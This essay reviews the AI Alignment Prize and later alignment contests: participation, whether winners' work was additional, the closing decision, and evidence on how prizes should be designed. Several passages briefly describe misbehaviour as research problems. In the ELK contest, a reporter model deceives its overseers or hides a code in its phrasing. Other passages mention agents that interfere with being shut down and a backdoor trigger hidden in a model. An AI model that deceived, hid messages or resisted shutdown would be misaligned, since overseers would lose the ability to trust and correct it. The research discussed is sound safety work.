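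The fourth round is the best available test, because by then anyone interested could read that the third had attracted only 12 people and that two of them had won. The fourth drew 10 entries, although it was open more than twice as long. This favours Slepnev's view, though it is only one round. But 12 and 10 are nearly the same, which fits the other commenter's expectation that the numbers would level off. Another comment in the thread described the last two rounds as a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size, and the first two as having drawn more entries than the organizers expected. If people mostly submit near the deadline, entries per round are a better guide than entries per month, and by that measure the decline had almost stopped.

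*When Everyone Can Submit* (2026), a theoretical study of contests that shortlist their entrants, warns that cutting the field too far may weaken incentives because prizes become easier to win. The fourth round, in which the judges paid twice what they had promised, showed no obvious sign of this.

### How much of the work was additional

The number of entries matters less if the prize produced work that people would otherwise not have done, finished or published. The best evidence comes from two winners. When a reader of the first results asked whether the entries would have been written anyway, Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* probably would not have been finished. He added that it had started him writing publicly and had led to all his posts since. He finished it before he had won anything, so the announcement and the deadline must have prompted him, along with at most the chance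 of winning money.

Kosoy, an established researcher, said that without the prize she would probably have written her learning-theoretic agenda much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, partly for reasons she called entirely subjective, but an essay felt suitable for this contest. She later thought that writing it had been the right use of her time regardless of the prize.

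Those two awards came to $12,500, or 21 percent of the total. Adding the $4,000 Garrabrant won for his later posts brings the sum to $16,500, just over a quarter. Winners have some reason to overstate a prize's effect, but both described a specific obstacle that it had removed. The figure leaves out winners who never commented on the question and people who did new work but didn't win, so the true share could be higher.

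Turner's case is less clear. The LessWrong worker had observed that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. Turner replied that during the third round he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and that he developed whitelisting in his spare time. He had no research funding during the school year and spent some of his time as a teaching assistant. His reply disproves the observation but doesn't show that the prize caused his work. He thought about whitelisting on his daily walks, in the shower and when bored in class, and he was developing it for an internship application. The core idea had come to him within an hour of starting to think about a well-known list of safety problems.

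The prize affected other people's schedules more than their work. Manheim had been considering a paper on adversarial Goodhart effects for a couple of years and tried to finish it for the second round. He missed the deadline and hoped to make the third. Another reader, who had been personally invited to enter, planned to rush a piece on how words and concepts refer to things, and remarked that the prize was working as intended. They found the reading useless and entered nothing. A third person considered writing more to pursue the money but did no extra work. Alexey Turchin asked whether he could submit a chapter on military AI, written with David Denkenberger, that was already due to appear in a book. It's hard to see what the prize could have added to that chapter. One commenter suggested surveying entrants, which would have been much more informative than these scattered remarks.

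### Rewarding work already under way

People began to dispute openly how much new work the prize caused when Everitt and Hutter won the second round. One commenter argued that if the aim was to stimulate work that would otherwise not exist, there was no point in giving first prize to a 67-page paper that was already in progress and happened to come out during the contest.

Christiano answered that excluding such work would only mean that he kept the money instead of an alignment researcher getting it, which would do little for his long-term goal of steady funding for good work. He also thought that excluding even just the obvious cases would have bad effects, because every winner would then need to make it look at least plausible that the prize had caused their work, and nobody could tell when it really had. He already wished there were less unspoken pressure to do this.

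One reader supported him by comparing the prize to forecasting. The reader argued that people who want their stated probabilities to match how often things happen should try to improve their overall accuracy score, treating any mismatch as a chance to raise it, and that a prize should likewise reward good output directly. Another reader thought that if the goal was to raise the standing of alignment research, the winners' motives didn't matter so long as people trusted the judges to choose the most useful work. A third would have liked to reward both usefulness and additional work, but saw no way to select for additional work without strange side effects.

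The critic accepted much of this but maintained that the 67-page paper was far beyond any fuzzy boundary. When an organizer asked how a rule might be phrased, the critic didn't want one, because people would tailor their entries to its wording, which is Goodhart's law again. The critic preferred as few rules as possible and judges who used unstated discretion, which would have let the judges pass over the paper without saying where the boundary lay.

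Christiano's case against a rule is convincing, but his reply is weaker on how the awards affected everyone else. If the complaints about professionals are representative, paying for the best work regardless of its origin drove away some people who would have done new work because of the prize. One commenter under the closing announcement defended the policy as an investment. They agreed that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, by itself, "burning cash", but argued that it shows other talented people that good work reliably earns money. Those people then need time, possibly more than a year, to reach the necessary level. The commenter argued that expecting important new work from unknown people within six months assumes that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can do it. On this view, the organizers stopped before they could have seen the main benefit.

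### The decision to close

In their January 2019 announcement, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. A commenter asked whether the decision was mainly theirs or Christiano's. Slepnev replied that he had proposed ending the prize and the others had agreed. Speaking only for himself, he said that it isn't fun to work on a project without growth, even for an important cause, and that he had no good ideas for changing the contest so that it would grow.

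Slepnev said that offering more money had been possible, so lack of money was not the reason. LessWrong's wiki page on the contest lists two bottlenecks, low prestige and the demands on the organizers' time. Running the contest did take time, but ten entries take less of it than forty. The commenter who had questioned the decision suggested running the contest a bit longer and cancelling it if a round produced nothing worth a prize, which would have risked very little. The round that had just ended produced *Embedded Agency* and attainable utility preservation. Slepnev's reason explains why he no longer wanted to run the prize, but it is a weak argument that the prize had stopped being useful.

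Mowshowitz promised to write up what he had learned, and asked people to remind him if he hadn't done so within a month. The first reminder came 12 hours early, from someone who also complained that the three men had said little in response to questions and suggestions. Another reminder followed. Later, someone who had found no write-up among Mowshowitz's posts since January asked whether he had ever published one. Nobody answered, and the write-up seems never to have appeared.

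## How to design such a prize: proposals and later contests

Readers of the closing announcement proposed half a dozen ways to redesign the prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev never tried them, but several later alignment contests, most of them much larger, tested some of the ideas.

### One prize for prestige, another for people without funding

One commenter wanted to split the contest into two prizes. The first would resemble famous prizes in other sciences and aim to raise the field's standing. The second would support people who couldn't get funding elsewhere. Its organizers would subtract from each award any salary, grants or other prizes the winner had already received for the same work.

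Subtracting salaries from the prize would have changed who got the money. A researcher who earns $100,000 a year and spends three months on a piece has already received $25,000 for it, so she would get none of a $7,500 prize, while a student who wrote the same piece in the evenings would keep all of it. Christiano objected to rewarding only additional work because it is hard to find out whether somebody would have done the work anyway, and organizers can check a salary more easily. But professionals would then have only the prestige prize to compete for, so a lot depends on whether prestige motivates them.

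Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, reviewed the research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They found few studies that separate a prize's effects from what would have happened without it. The evidence was stronger for recognition prizes, which honour work already done, than for inducement prizes, which sponsors announce in advance to get people to work on a stated problem. The AI Alignment Prize had features of both, since the organizers announced it in advance but paid for good work whether or not the prize had prompted it.

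The study that most impressed the reviewers, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi, covers 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years but had won nothing. In the five to ten years after the award, the winning topics produced 40 percent more papers than their matches, attracted 37 percent more newcomers and kept 55 percent more of their existing scientists. Funding did not explain the difference. Matching on past growth can't rule out that prize committees are simply good at spotting topics about to take off, but the findings are still relevant to a young field, which needs newcomers who stay.

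Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes affect invention. In it, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined about 15,000 entries to the competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. Each additional medal was associated with 11 percent more entrants, as was doubling the prize money. The association between prizes and patents was statistically significant only between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of technology. In those years, each additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents (the review's summary table gives 5 percent), and doubling the prize money with 1 percent more.

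The reviewers conclude that prestige motivates people more than money, though they call the evidence mixed. I would put more weight on "mixed".

Adding a medal and doubling the money are changes of different sizes, so the percentages don't show which matters more. Boudreau and Lakhani ran a randomized experiment with more than 500 programmers, some of whom could win $1,000 while the rest could win no cash. The chance of winning money nearly doubled performance. Across the studies, though, larger sums seem to add little.

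Making a prize prestigious is also expensive. Jim English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, told the consultancy McKinsey that a $50,000 prize may cost $500,000 or more a year to run, once the sponsor has paid for publicity, nominations and administration.

It also depends on who the judges are. When AI Alignment Awards launched two contests in late 2022, one machine-learning researcher complained that the four judges had, at a quick count, one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between them. He wrote that it would look to outsiders as if the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a single senior researcher willing to entertain its ideas. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers.

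The organizers replied that they had chosen judges who understood the two problems, including people who had first-authored early papers on each, and that established academics were not their main audience. The critic was unconvinced and guessed that over 60 percent of his lab would react as he had described. Both sides had a point. The people best able to judge work in a new field are often unknown outside it, which is less of a problem for a prize meant to bring in newcomers than for one meant to impress academics.

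### Paying whenever work is good enough

The commenter who proposed two prizes wanted the one for unfunded people to run continuously. Judges would pay as soon as a piece passed a subjective threshold, which they could raise or lower to suit the budget and the quality of submissions. If enough prizes worked like this, a productive researcher might be able to live on them. That would take far more money than Christiano had offered. Someone who needs $60,000 a year would have to win twelve $5,000 awards, and supporting twenty such people would cost $1.2 million a year.

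The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, tried a threshold, but only in January and February 2022. Its contest was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. In the center's example, an AI predicts what a camera watching a diamond will show. If a thief hacks the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the AI's own knowledge. But training could produce a reporter that says whatever a person watching the video would believe, because both kinds of reporter give the same answers wherever people can check.

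Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known ways training methods failed. Any proposal that avoided all of them would earn at least $5,000, even if the judges then thought of a new way to break it. The top prize was $50,000. There was no fixed pool, so one entrant's prize did not reduce another's.

Two groups of entries show how the threshold worked. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers differ depending on whether the diamond is there, even though the video is the same. A dishonest reporter can pass by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. The center had already listed that kind of failure, so the best of these entries got only an honorable mention. Others proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. The simplest versions fail because the reporter can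 hide a code in its phrasing. Entrants who blocked such codes won prizes, having forced the center to think of a subtler code hidden in the choice of which plausible story to tell.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The honorable mentions resemble the smaller prizes that the LessWrong worker suggested in the 2019 thread for good efforts that fell short.

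The center still had to use judgment despite its stated threshold. It admitted that it made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. But the rules did reduce the advantage of waiting to submit, which a reader had complained about in 2017. The center could publish an idea, with credit, alongside a way to break it. Later entries then had to withstand that as well, so anyone who held an idea back risked facing a stricter test.

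### A narrow question or an open call

Christiano had already tried a prize with a narrow question in spring 2018, while the AI Alignment Prize was in its second round. He offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach, iterated amplification, was doomed. In this approach, a person works on a task with copies of an AI, a new AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats with the new AI.

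Christiano gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility from small pieces of a task, $3,000 to Eric Langlois, and $2,000 for a post that clearly explained a constraint on the design. Langlois had criticized a plan to protect the system from malicious inputs by letting each component see very little. He argued that the components together could still carry out any computation, so an attacker might control the whole system without corrupting any one component. Christiano said the exercise had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain himself better. For $10,000, he got criticism he could use directly, whereas the winners of the open contest mostly addressed different questions.

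A narrow question also makes it easier to start. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that entrants needed little background and had to make only "a single 'move and counter-move'", with examples to copy, rather than tackle an overwhelming research problem. He spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000, or $500 to $750 an hour, but he sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center, which ruled him ineligible. Another participant recalled that many junior researchers used the contest to test whether theoretical work suited them, and that people held weekend retreats about it.

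The center found some new ideas and counterexamples, but most submissions explored approaches its staff had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. This repetition was less of a drawback than it might have been, because one of the contest's main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

AI Alignment Awards asked two narrow questions: how to stop an AI from learning the wrong goal in training, and how to design one that lets people shut it down. The organizers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The largest prize awarded was $16,000. It went to Elliott Thornley, who proved theorems about why useful agents tend to interfere with their shutdown button and proposed training agents to have no preference about when someone presses it. Another proposal won $11,000. Akash quotes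 a judge who said it "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest was much broader, inviting arguments that might change the funder's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Several winners argued that particular dangers were less likely than many people thought. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) said that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) gives the total paid as $225,000.

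| Contest | Question | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Open | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Latent knowledge, 2022 | One narrow problem | 197 | 32 | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022 to 2023 | Two narrow problems | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Broad, on timing and risk | 135 | 6 | $225,000 |

These contests drew three to five times as many entries as the AI Alignment Prize had at its peak. Their larger prizes probably helped, but the field was also much larger by then. The broad contest drew more entries than AI Alignment Awards and fewer than the latent-knowledge contest, so the figures don't show that narrow questions attract more people. The clearer advantage of a narrow question is that entrants know what the judges want.

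### Longer commitments and nominations

One commenter in 2019 thought organizers should promise at the outset to keep a prize going for a long time. People would then start six-month projects, confident of a reward at the end. The commenter admitted that such a promise is expensive "in terms of both money and trust". Another reader suggested holding the contest only once every two years.

The agricultural prizes offer some support for planning ahead. Brunt and colleagues thought the fixed rotation worked because it gave inventors more time to prepare. But a long series also needs the right prize structure. Kudymowa and colleagues report that Hofstetter and colleagues invited people to two contests in a row. Some contests gave all the money to a single winner, and others split the same sum among the top 20. The single-winner contests produced better ideas at first, but people who had won nothing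 in them put in less effort and produced less innovative ideas the second time. Kudymowa and colleagues therefore suggest a single winner for a one-off contest and several prizes for a series, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev had in theirs.

Another reader proposed accepting nominations, so that authors would not have to submit their own work. This would help modest or busy people, and nobody would lose a contest they had chosen to enter. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. Schukraft said the tournament's results were the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. The Alignment Research Center also gave $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before its contest opened.

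However, nominations might concentrate awards even more, because people nominate those they have heard of. Ma and Uzzi studied more than 10,000 winners of scientific prizes and found that 64 percent had won two and 14 percent had won five or more. Recognition can also affect other researchers in the winner's area. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that after a scientist won a prestigious medical research appointment, papers by others in the same area received fewer citations, except in very neglected areas, where they received more. In 2018, alignment was probably neglected enough to benefit from such recognition.

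### Support for beginners

Slepnev changed his mind about competitions after hearing how Turner had developed his ideas in his spare time. He decided that money would do more good by bringing people into the field than by rewarding the best work, and that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". He suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. One reader thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on projects together, had already been significantly more effective than the prize.

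Another commenter proposed a prize of a few thousand dollars that a person could win only once. Past winners could mentor newcomers and receive a smaller sum whenever a newcomer they mentored won. This would give experienced people a reason to bring in competitors, although entrants might name a friend as their mentor to collect the money.

Others replied that mentors' time was scarce and that most people able to mentor were already doing so. Senior researchers also had to do research and evaluate grants, so paying them to mentor would take time from that work. One suggestion was to learn general research skills from mentors in other fields. But Kosoy then offered about four hours a week and asked how to let people know, which suggests that the shortage was partly a failure to match mentors with students. Someone could have fixed the matching cheaply, even though money can't create experienced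 researchers quickly.

A prize can also lead to steadier support. ALTER, a research organization, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda submitted before October 1, 2023, and said it might hire the winner to continue the work. Grants remove the risk of working unpaid by funding people before they start. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, announced the first recipients from its £27 million programme in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But grantmakers have to decide in advance whom to trust, which is hardest with unknown applicants.

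### Saying in advance what counts as success

That difficulty is central to Delaney's case for prizes in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026). He thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution, and publicity adds to the reward. Solutions to alignment problems are often hard to verify. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution, even to a narrow part of the problem, in enough detail for a technical prize, and warns that entrants will exploit badly chosen criteria. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", which a diverse panel would award only if it was highly certain, but he prefers to reward partial progress. Annual prizes for the best papers would do that, though they would take up expert judges' time.

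Delaney is more hopeful about hardware for verifying how people use AI chips, where engineers can state exactly what they need. He also mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a model and challenged people to find it. Judging is easy because the organizers already know the answer. But he notes that research on the inner workings of models changes direction quickly, so a prize for one method could be much less relevant within a year.

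*Pulling on AI safety with money* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes spending a few million dollars on choosing and defining outcomes before committing billions to prizes for them. Investors could then fund promising teams in return for a share of the winnings, which would help researchers who can't afford to work unpaid. The essay also describes, as a warning, a contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation that holds large technology competitions. The organizers changed the rules partway through, and many teams left. Several remaining teams met the published objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody received the grand prize.

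One reader replied that many technical alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that where one exists, an AI researcher may already be able to work on the problem without a prize. The essay's author answered that AI does best when it can measure gradual improvement, so prizes should target problems where success is clearly defined but no one knows how to achieve it, such as building a model with formally proven properties.

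The latent-knowledge contest suggests a partial answer to Delaney's doubt. The Alignment Research Center could not say what a solution would look like, but it could list how existing proposals failed and pay for any proposal that avoided those failures. This approach requires researchers to have studied a problem closely enough to know how proposals typically fail, which was true of few alignment problems in 2018.

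A commenter on Delaney's post proposed judging work later, with a $1 billion fund to reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years. Each year's contributions would be assessed annually for the next ten years, each time by a new jury with $10 million to award, making 100 awards in all. Juries could then reward work whose value took a decade to become clear, without anyone having to define success beforehand. The commenter said everything would depend on picking the juries and getting them to describe what they would count as success.
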